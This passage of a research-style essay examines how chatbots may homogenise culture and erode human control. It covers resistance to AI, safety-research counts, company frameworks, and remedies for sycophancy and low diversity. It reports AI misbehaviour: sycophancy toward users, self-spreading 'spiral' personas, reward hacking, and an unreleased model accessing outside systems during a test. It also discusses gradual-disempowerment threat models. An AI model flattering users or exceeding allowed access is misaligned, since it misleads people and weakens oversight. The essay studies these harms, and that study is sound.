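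Recent events show that balancing feedback exists. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes in 2025 and attempts to sabotage AI development by corrupting its training data. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). AI was also a prominent issue in the American midterm elections that November, when candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local contests, but judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

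Most of this resistance concerns money or children. That gives some support to the weaker version of Sahoo's claim, because people notice a lost job or a higher bill more easily than a change in their own values. Parents can compare their children's schooling with their own and ask a school board to act, but an adult whose opinions are slowly drifting towards a chatbot's has no similar comparison to make and no similar body to ask.

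### Resistance that comes too late

Resistance can fail because it takes time to organise, so its success could depend on how fast AI spreads. Suppose AI's share of the decisions about which culture spreads doubles every two years. If the public objects when the share reaches 20%, and passing a law takes four years, AI will make 80% of those decisions by the time the law takes effect. If the share doubles only every eight years, it will have reached about 28% by then.

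Jedlička accepts much of this. He notes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order. His argument makes it less plausible that people would gradually lose control without resisting, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

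People's power to resist also depends on whether anyone needs them. Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 won limits on the use of AI because the studios needed scripts. A strike by people whom AI had already replaced would not hurt their former employers. Governments have also needed soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. Citizens could still vote, but a state that no longer depended on them could more easily ignore their votes.

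AI may also shape the resistance. The users who pressed OpenAI to restore GPT-4o were campaigning for an AI model, apparently with pleas it had helped to write. Jedlička expects such loyalty to grow among people who depend on AI for work or companionship, and thinks they could come into conflict with groups that AI has harmed. Opponents of AI who draft their leaflets with a chatbot might adopt its framing, as people did in the experiments with writing assistants. But the chatbot could also help a small group with no money write and translate letters and understand the law. In a footnote, Jedlička raises the more worrying possibility that a far more capable AI could predict social upheavals and steer them.

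*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses less concern, offering a guess that such outcomes are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It questions why society couldn't respond to problems as they emerged, and whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that shared their goals might decide better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

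Whether people lose control of their future depends largely on whether they can take decisions back from AI. A hospital might let AI choose treatments but keep training doctors who can overrule it. If the AI was wrong about a common disease, those doctors could step in. A hospital that had stopped training doctors would have to keep trusting the AI or leave patients untreated. Only the second hospital is losing its means of recovery under the two conditions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* However, that paper's measure of human influence does not specify how influence is divided among people. If only a few executives could switch the AI off, humanity would still have some control, but most people would have little.

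### From chatbots to autonomous systems

Current chatbots can contribute to the early stages of gradual disempowerment by influencing what people say and value, and perhaps by locking in false beliefs. But they still depend on people to use them, pay for them and act on what they write. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and spiral personas became less common. A harm that a company can undo by withdrawing a model is not a permanent loss of control, although the company may have little reason to withdraw a harmful model that its customers enjoy.

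Sharma and colleagues expect a stage between chatbots and autonomous AI in which people compete with other people who use AI, before they compete with AI alone. If AI users work faster but their work doesn't reflect their values, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want while people still hold all the jobs. Not every lost skill matters here, since someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars still gets where they want to go.

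Their example is a plan to clear a forest for development. A resident who values the forest but is short of time asks a chatbot to write her comment to the authorities, and the draft doesn't express her view. Suppose 1,000 residents comment, with 600 against the plan and 400 in favour, and chatbots turn one objection in four into a neutral remark. The authorities would count 450 objections, so the majority against the plan would shrink from 200 to 50. If the chatbots softened one objection in three, the two sides would look equal. Every comment would still carry a resident's name, and nobody's values would have changed. Residents could prevent this by reading the drafts carefully, but checking everything would make them slower than people who don't.

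The later stages would require AI systems to produce culture for one another over long periods without needing people. They would also require companies, governments and security forces to run without workers who could refuse to cooperate. The agents on Moltbook are a small step in this direction, but people set them up and can switch them off.

Tests of how chatbots influence individuals can't show how close a society is to those later stages. Testing whether institutions can still work without AI would be more useful. A newspaper or a ministry could turn its AI systems off for a week each year and record how much of its normal work the staff completed. If that share fell steadily from 90% to 40% over several years, people would be losing the means to take back control, even if the institution worked perfectly for the other 51 weeks of each year.

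## How much of AI safety work deals with these harms?

Few published papers on AI safety study how chatbots change people's beliefs, habits or culture. Safety rules mostly cover deliberate manipulation rather than unintended changes. The size of the research gap depends on which work is classed as safety research. Much of the best work on these harms comes from psychologists and economists, who often publish outside the AI conferences included in most counts of safety papers.

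### Counting the papers

The largest count, in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Silva used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as mainly about safety, ethics, reliability or something else. A more detailed check then removed papers that treated safety or ethics as a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

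Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics research. But only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. The safety share hardly changed as the field grew.

Silva mainly wanted to know how safety research treats racism. The 11% covers papers that mention harm to people, so it would include a paper on biased hiring software as well as research on cultural harm. The list of topics is a better guide to how much research deals with cultural harm. Of the ethics papers, 187 were mainly about misinformation and public discourse, and 33 were mainly about environmental and societal impact. Together they make up about 0.3% of all the papers, and many of them may have nothing to do with chatbots.

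Silva also reports that about 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while only about 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from systems already in use. An automated test can show that a chatbot agrees with users too often, but it can't show that those users become less willing to apologise.

Few of the safety papers directly addressed catastrophic risks either. Only 28 were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them to find their weaknesses, or how to train them to behave well. This research could reduce technical risks without mentioning them, and better training could also reduce sycophancy. Counting only the papers that mention a harm therefore understates the amount of work that might help prevent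 it.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked more specifically for research on threats to thinking and mental health. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on these threats. Two were about addiction, and none were about deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on AI. Such threats mostly harm individuals, and the search did not cover shared beliefs or norms.

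They also searched the technical reports that accompanied seven companies' models between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, and weapons and cybersecurity received more attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction received very little attention.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. A search for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion" found only 6 company papers and 16 university papers, with credit for joint papers divided among institutions. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The search terms also included "reward hacking",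 where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, so some of these papers may not be about effects on people.

Strauss and colleagues criticise the companies in particular, but the universities did little better on these topics. The 6 company papers are 0.39% of the companies' output, and the 16 university papers are 0.45% of the universities'. The difference was much larger for misinformation, which about 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers covered.

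### Two research communities

Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. In a network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers each, 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the safety and ethics communities.

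The boundary between the fields is less sharp than these figures make it look. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by counting keywords from each field, and about half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both. People who rarely write together may also read and use one another's work, which a co-authorship map doesn't show.

Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who feared that a superintelligent system would pursue the wrong goals. Ethics research grew out of work on fairness and accountability in systems that already affect people, such as facial recognition and software that assesses job applicants. Safety researchers therefore tend to look for faults in a model, while ethics researchers tend to look for injustice to a particular group.

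Tests for dangerous model behavior and checks for harm to particular groups can both miss slow cultural change. A model may pass every test for deception and dangerous abilities, and its influence may affect everybody slightly instead of harming one group badly. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers also complain that recommendations from ethics are hard to turn into engineering. "Don't make society more uniform" would be especially hard to implement, because a developer would need to know how much uniformity is too much and how to detect it in a single reply.

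Sycophancy has attracted more technical research than lock-in or homogenisation of values. This may be because it is a fault that developers can measure in a model, as well as a cause of harm to relationships.

### What the counts miss

Part of the contrast between 11% and 78% comes from how safety is defined. Silva deliberately used the narrow definition found in company safety frameworks, which centres on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. This definition classes most research on social harm, such as work on social bias in chatbots, as ethics, so safety research inevitably appears to neglect it. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition, and Silva classified only 27% of their safety papers as safety.

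Different definitions also change the apparent size of the field. Chalkidis and Søgaard classified about 12% of the 2025 papers they examined as safety research, nearly twice Silva's 6.4%, although the conferences covered by the two studies overlap heavily.

Keyword searches miss papers that use other words. A paper on lock-in might refer to "feedback loops" or "opinion dynamics" without mentioning mental health or addiction. But even if Chalkidis and Søgaard's search found only one in ten relevant papers, the true number would still be about 100, or less than 0.6% of the total.

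Conference counts also leave out journals, where social scientists publish much of their work. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs appeared in *Science*, Doshi and Hauser's story-writing experiment in *Science Advances*, and Glickman and Sharot's work on biased feedback in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Neither Silva's count nor Chalkidis and Søgaard's would include any of these. Strauss and colleagues included journals, but only for papers with an author at one of the 11 institutions they covered.

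All of these counts are also somewhat out of date. The counts by Silva and by Chalkidis and Søgaard end in 2025, and the one by Strauss and colleagues ends in March 2025, a month before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Research on sycophancy and delusions has expanded since then. Its share of the total may have risen less, because the number of AI papers is also growing quickly.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into categories, none of which concerned cultural effects. The study included only technical research on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents. It excluded work on the social settings in which people use AI, so its results are not evidence that the companies ignored such work.

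Finally, the number of papers is a crude measure of effort. The huge British persuasion experiments count as one paper, and so does a small test that a student runs in an afternoon. Companies also do safety work that they never publish, partly because of commercial secrecy and the trouble of writing a paper, according to Delaney and colleagues. OpenAI's promise to test new models for sycophancy would not be included in these counts, though it could protect more people than a dozen papers.

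### Who does the work?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is one of the few safety organisations with a substantial programme on how AI influences people. Its researchers took part in the British persuasion experiments. It has also promoted research on what it calls systemic safety, which Delaney and colleagues describe as reducing risks by focusing on the contexts where AI systems operate.

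Anthropic has a team that studies how its models affect society, and its researchers worked with academics on the analysis of Claude conversations. OpenAI studies its models' persuasive abilities and their effects on users' emotional well-being. Google DeepMind (2026) ran experiments on people's attitudes and behaviour, comparing the effects of an AI that steered them, explicitly or otherwise, with those of non-AI material. The researchers measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and how well it succeeded.

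Academic work is spread across many disciplines. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin worked on both the podcast study and *Machine culture*. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen produced both Chalkidis and Søgaard's count and the study of how many different claims chatbots make. Groups at Stanford and Cornell have studied sycophancy and persuasion. Most of this work examines individuals or collections of text. Very few teams follow the same population long enough to see whether its norms change.

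Limited access to data restricts what academics can study. Moore and colleagues had chat logs from 19 people, and Qiu and colleagues relied on conversations from a third-party website. AI companies can see conversations from hundreds of millions of users, but they decide which results to release. Their own studies also have gaps. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing users' identities, covered people using Anthropic's own app but not those using its models through other businesses' products.

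### What do the companies' rules cover?

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Some of these frameworks cover deliberate manipulation, but unintended cultural change is almost entirely absent.

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of its main risk categories. Its first framework had a "critical" level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its strictest tracking for risks that meet five criteria:

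- There is a plausible path from the ability to the harm.
- Researchers can measure the ability.
- The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm was not possible in the same form with the tools of 2021.
- People would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

Slow cultural change fits these criteria badly. A weaker habit of apologising or a narrower range of ideas has no death toll, and nobody can estimate its cost in dollars. Gradual harm also fails the last criterion if people can still correct it. Permanent lock-in would meet that criterion, but nobody yet has a test that OpenAI could use to predict it.

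OpenAI now handles the risk of persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI argues that many of the problems need solutions from society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that this does not excuse OpenAI from acting as well. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

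OpenAI has since brought harmful manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations and also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a security test. A technical risk prompted that revision, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still organised the company's safeguards for released models around misuse and misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers don't want.

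Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. In the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in important situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change a great deal.

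Although that description could fit a chatbot that changes people's beliefs by accident, Google lists manipulation under misuse, which it defines as harm by people who exploit a model's abilities. The category would therefore exclude a popular chatbot that slowly made its users more alike. In April 2026, Google introduced a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe. It covers weapons and misalignment but not manipulation, although it might be the best place for gradual social harms.

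Anthropic deals with these harms mainly in its instructions to the model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for more dangerous models, concentrates on weapons and on AI that can do AI research. The October 2024 version acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky, but left persuasion out because Anthropic thought it was too poorly understood.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 goes further than any of the frameworks described here. Under it, Claude should respect people's ability to reach their own conclusions, and avoid flattery and unhealthy dependence. It also covers unintended cultural change, including the concern that one model talking to so many people could affect society more than an individual could, possibly by making opinions more uniform. But a constitution guides what Claude does in each conversation, and Claude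 can't see whether a million reasonable replies are making people more alike. The document sets no level of uniformity at which Anthropic would have to act.

Some smaller developers also address more than deliberate misuse. According to Silva, the Canadian company Cohere's safety framework covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory results, and the chipmaker NVIDIA's covers large-scale unlawful discrimination. Neither provision is specifically about culture, but Cohere's shows that a safety framework need not assume a malicious user.

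### Official codes and reports

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four named risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework lists the same four.

The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. "Strategic" suggests a purpose, so accidental cultural change doesn't fit easily. The code also requires companies to look for other large-scale risks to society, including risks to public mental health and democratic processes. A regulator could argue that widespread sycophancy or homogenisation is one of these risks, but the code doesn't name either.

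The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review written for governments, has a wider scope. Silva notes that it divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It treats deliberate manipulation as malicious use, and its systemic risks include threats to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking and heavy reliance on AI companions. It therefore covers some unintended harms, but it focuses more on individual autonomy than on shared norms. It has no legal force, so companies are not required to act on it.

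### Why is there a gap?

Companies have commercial reasons to reduce some harms before others. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that customers want accurate and inoffensive answers, so a company that reduces errors and hate speech also improves its product. A company would lose business if it encouraged people to use its chatbot less. Strauss and colleagues add that research on harm to customers could expose a company to lawsuits.

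Commercial incentives explain the companies' choices better than the universities'. If they were the main cause, universities should devote a much larger share of their papers to sycophancy, persuasion and addiction than companies do, but the shares were almost equal. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that academics have come to follow the companies' agenda because the companies have the money, the computing power and many of the best researchers. That may be partly true, but ethics research, which mostly addresses harm to people, has stayed at 5% to 7% of conference papers, so academics can pursue subjects that the companies neglect.

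Regulation is another likely influence, since companies prioritize harms that could get them fined or banned. OpenAI's two frameworks are some evidence of this. The company left persuasion out of the one it designed for itself, then included manipulation in the one it wrote to meet legal obligations. Regulation may also explain why companies concentrate on deliberate manipulation rather than cultural drift, since the EU code names only the first of these.

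Strauss and colleagues also blame an emphasis on existential risk, which leads researchers to look for danger inside the model. Delaney and colleagues confirm that all three companies they studied were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. But Silva found that only 28 safety papers directly addressed several of the best-known catastrophic risks, so work on catastrophes is unlikely to have crowded out everything else. Most researchers seem to have chosen problems they can study with a model and a benchmark.

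Measurement may therefore be the most important obstacle. A researcher can test a model for hate speech with a thousand prompts in an afternoon, and others can repeat the test on the next model. To find out whether a chatbot changes a norm, a researcher has to recruit users, follow them for months and compare them with similar people who don't use it, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

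Small effects make this much harder. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a 10-point shift takes about 100 people in each group, while detecting a half-point shift takes about 39,000. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect one-twentieth the size needs 400 times as many people. A half-point shift across a billion users could still matter, but few academic teams could afford a study large enough to detect it.

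These obstacles reinforce one another. Without a reliable way to measure the risk, OpenAI's criteria exclude it, regulators have no threshold to enforce and young researchers are unlikely to publish quickly. Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that their list of causes rests heavily on their own impressions, and nobody has tested how much each one contributes. Researchers could start by checking whether work on manipulation grew faster than work on homogenisation after the EU code named only manipulation. If it did, regulation would look like a strong cause, because both subjects are hard to measure and neither offers companies an obvious profit.

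## Which remedies exist, and do they work?

Developers can make a chatbot's answers more varied and less sycophantic, but nobody has shown that any remedy prevents or reverses changes in a population's beliefs or norms. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the trials with people have measured individuals over short periods.

### Training for variety

Ordinary post-training scores each answer separately, so it keeps favouring the highest-scoring idea no matter how often the model has already used it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, DARLING, that also rewards an answer for differing from the model's other answers.

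The model writes eight answers to each request. A reward model scores each answer's quality, and another program judges which answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity.

Suppose a model writes eight metaphors about time. Six compare it to a river and have a quality of 0.8, one compares it to a thief and has 0.7, and one is nonsense and has 0.1. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average. If the score is quality alone, the average is 0.70, so the river answers become more likely and the thief answer stays as likely as before. DARLING instead multiplies quality by the share of the other answers that are different. Each river answer differs from two of the other seven, so it scores 0.8 × 2/7 ≈ 0.23. The thief and the nonsense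 differ from all seven, so they still score 0.70 and 0.10. The average is now 0.27, and only the thief answer becomes more likely. Because quality is still part of the score, an answer can't earn a high reward just by being strange.

The researchers trained two of Meta's Llama models on 10,000 requests from WildChat. In a test of novelty, the smaller model gave 5.3 distinct answers per request before this training, 2.1 after training for quality alone, and 5.5 after training with DARLING. DARLING also improved the model's scores for general quality and creative writing. When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the larger model originally said "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it named three different shops in four attempts.

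On a set of hard requests, the smaller model scored slightly lower with DARLING (31.1%) than with ordinary training (33.9%), a difference within the margin of error. The choice of diversity measure matters more. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word phrases instead of different meanings, models working on mathematics problems often raised their diversity scores by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

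Developers can also alter a model after training, as *CreativityNeuro* (2026) does by adjusting some of the model's internal numbers. When six models were asked for unrelated words, their ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of their output before the adjustment and about 15% after it. Rewording the request is even easier. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among answers with an identifiable main idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so part of the added variety may lie in the wording.

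All of these tests examined models' output. More varied output should give different users different ideas, but nobody has tested whether this makes those users' own writing or thinking less alike.

### Training and testing against sycophancy

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to test for sycophancy before release and to let volunteers try some new versions early. Anthropic has published a more detailed account of an attempted fix.

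Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back. For training, the researchers wrote artificial relationship conversations containing the same kinds of pushback. The model gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded both answers against Anthropic's constitution.

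Anthropic then gave the new models the opening of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other topics too. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models. Claude models also graded both the training and the results, so they may have missed the same faults in both. The test did not measure whether users went on to make better decisions.

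A model can also become less sycophantic by changing its answers less often, even when it is wrong. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions along with suggested answers. Half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that training methods often involve the same trade-off. A release test should therefore check whether a model changes its answer for good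 reasons and resists bad ones.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares how models behave in their public apps and through the interface that programmers use. Testing only one may not show what most users encounter.

Less sycophantic chatbots may be less popular. In the user studies of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an objective chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, though they talked with both for about as long. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people enjoyed a chatbot less, and found it less useful, when it was made more sycophantic than usual. Users may like roughly the amount of agreement they already get. If so, companies have little reason to increase sycophancy but may lose some approval by reducing it.

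### Removing texts that spread personas

Developers could train a filter to find the seeds, spores and manifestos of spiral personas and remove them from training data. No one seems to have published a test of this remedy. Suppose a collection of a billion texts contains 1,000 of these persona texts, and the filter catches 95% of them while wrongly removing one harmless text in a thousand. It would delete 950 persona texts and about a million harmless ones. That is only 0.1% of the collection, but the harmless texts removed would mostly be fiction, religious writing and journalism about AI.

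Filtering the training data would probably have done little against the first wave, since almost no such manifestos existed before 2025. It also doesn't stop users from pasting a seed straight into a chat. A model that had never read about spiral personas might even be worse at recognising one and warning the user. Developers could instead keep the texts in the training data and train the model to respond to them sensibly.

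### Changes to the product

A company can limit how much a chatbot remembers between conversations, so that false beliefs and personas don't carry over. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so in general. Limiting memory would also remove useful context. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Opus 4.7 said no, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A chatbot without that context could have judged only the messages.

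Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several voices at once, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact checker, so that users have to compare answers. The closest evidence they cite from real users is a trial with 94 university students. Students whose chatbot asked questions instead of supplying answers did better on their research projects and on a measure of reflective thinking. But that chatbot had only one voice, so the trial is better evidence for prompting users to think than for adding voices.

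Several voices can also increase pressure to conform. In another experiment that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. If one model plays every character, the characters may share assumptions even when they appear to disagree. Comparing voices takes effort, and users may learn to ignore the sceptic. Hardly anyone has tested such designs on the same users over time.

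A chatbot could also prompt people to reflect or stop. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) suggests doing this when a user keeps asking for validation. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompts to reflect led people searching with AI to explore a topic more broadly and ask more critical questions. Chalkidis and Søgaard want chatbots to encourage people to use them less, which would go against the companies' financial interest.

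Ending a conversation may be the wrong response to someone in distress. Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic uses training and product features to direct people who mention suicide or self-harm to helplines, professionals, friends or family. These measures are already in use, but finding out whether they work would require knowing how many people contact someone and how they fare afterwards.

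### Laws and outside monitoring

Some American states regulate companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure, and operators must remind users they know are minors to take breaks. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

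These rules may protect individuals, but they are unlikely to do much to limit chatbots' influence on beliefs. People in the persuasion experiments usually knew they were talking to a machine, and still changed their minds. Counting crisis referrals can't show whether companion chatbots are changing what people expect from friends. Sahoo proposes broader rules, including limits on designs that exploit loneliness and a requirement that platforms show they aren't displacing human support.

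Regulators would need data to enforce such a duty. Companies can already monitor some trends across many conversations. Anthropic's study of personal guidance, for example, started from a random sample of one million conversations. But transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or who people would otherwise have asked for advice, so Anthropic suggests interviewing users afterwards.

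Outside researchers could check and extend this work if they had access to the data. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The Act covers a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot counts as one of these services. A similar right to request chatbot data could give researchers totals and trends, or let them run analyses on a company's computers without seeing anyone's messages.

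### Could an index measure cultural influence?

Sahoo proposes a cultural influence index to show how far people still control their culture. It is a weighted sum of four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Production is 1 minus AI's share of the attention that people give to culture.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what audiences see that people meaningfully oversee.
- Participation is the time people spend interacting with one another, divided by the total time they spend interacting with people and with AI.
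- Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human-made culture. It uses entropy, the logarithm of the effective number that Wright and colleagues used to count claims.

Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed seats for cultural communities, would set the weights, and their decisions would bind regulators. If any measure fell by more than a set amount within 12 months, regulators would have to hold a review, with the burden of proof on the companies. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release.

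Each measure is hard to interpret. Measuring production requires deciding who made a song or essay that a person and a chatbot wrote together. Oversight counts as meaningful only if people overrule the algorithm often enough, so an editor who overrules good recommendations at random can score higher than one who accepts them. Someone who spends two hours a day with friends and adds an hour with a chatbot lowers their participation score from 1 to 0.67, even though their time with friends hasn't changed.

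The diversity measure shows how varied AI-made culture is but not whose culture it includes. If people produce two local styles equally often and AI produces two foreign styles equally often, AI gets a perfect diversity score even though it has left out both local styles. The comparison with human work also needs a reliable sample of that work, which Schaeffer and colleagues could not collect online.

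The trigger for a review could miss the slow changes that the index is meant to detect. If only a fall of more than five points in a year triggers a review, participation could drop four points every year, from 90 to 50 in a decade, without triggering one. A limit on the total decline since a fixed date would solve this problem.

Reaching agreement would be even harder. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only in a particular context, and that the people affected should say which differences matter. This supports using assemblies, but if each country chooses its own categories and weights, the totals can't be compared. Sahoo would give communities seats according to their "cultural stake", but someone would have to measure that stake. He concedes that organised interests could capture an assembly, that official lists of a community's values could keep those values from changing,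 and that citizens might freely choose more AI even if the index falls.

Governments could still publish some of the components separately. For example, time-use surveys could track how long people spend with friends and with chatbots. A fall in time with friends would justify an investigation, even if nobody agreed on how to combine that measure with others, such as the variety of pop songs.

### Testing a population instead of an answer

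A test that grades one answer at a time cannot detect a change in a population. If medicine and engineering would suit a group of students equally well, a chatbot that recommends each subject to half the students gets the same score as one that recommends medicine to all of them. Comparing many answers would reveal the difference between the chatbots, but not whether the students followed the advice or repeated it to their friends.

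Testing a chatbot's answers can also mislead researchers about its effect on users. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann covering 30 kinds of decisions, such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger, 1,500 people first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did, even though it gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite effect. The effect was weaker with the more sycophantic chatbot, but that chatbot did not push people apart.

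This is probably because users learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. The ordinary chatbot also made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. The result weakens the claim that sycophantic advice generally makes people more extreme, although these decisions were less personal than a quarrel with a partner. It also shows that remedies can conflict. Less sycophancy would probably have brought people's choices even closer together, which is welcome on factual questions but could count as homogenisation on matters of taste.

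A study of cultural change would have to observe communities over several years. Companies already run randomised trials in which a small group of users tries a new model, but these trials measure ratings and usage, and short ones may miss slow effects. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect. Heavier users were lonelier, but loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot more.

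Suppose a company wants to test a version of its chatbot trained for variety. It could randomly divide 585 towns into three equal groups and give the new version to no users in the first group, half in the second and nearly all in the third. Before the trial and every year for three years, researchers would survey residents who agreed to take part, including some who never use chatbots. Participants would answer open-ended questions without AI, rate disputed claims and describe how they had handled recent quarrels. After two years everyone would get the same version, so the last survey would show whether any differences had lasted.

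The most informative comparison would be among people who never had the new version. If they changed more in towns where nearly everyone else had it, the influence must have spread from person to person. If only users changed, the new version would have affected many people individually.

The trial needs so many towns because neighbours resemble one another. Detecting a one-point shift in opinion would take about 9,800 people per group if their opinions were independent, by the same calculation that gave 39,000 for a half-point shift. Surveying m people per town multiplies that number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the opinions of two residents of the same town. With 100 people per town and a ρ of 0.01, each group needs about 19,500 people, or 195 towns. With 500 people per town, each group would still need about 117 towns.

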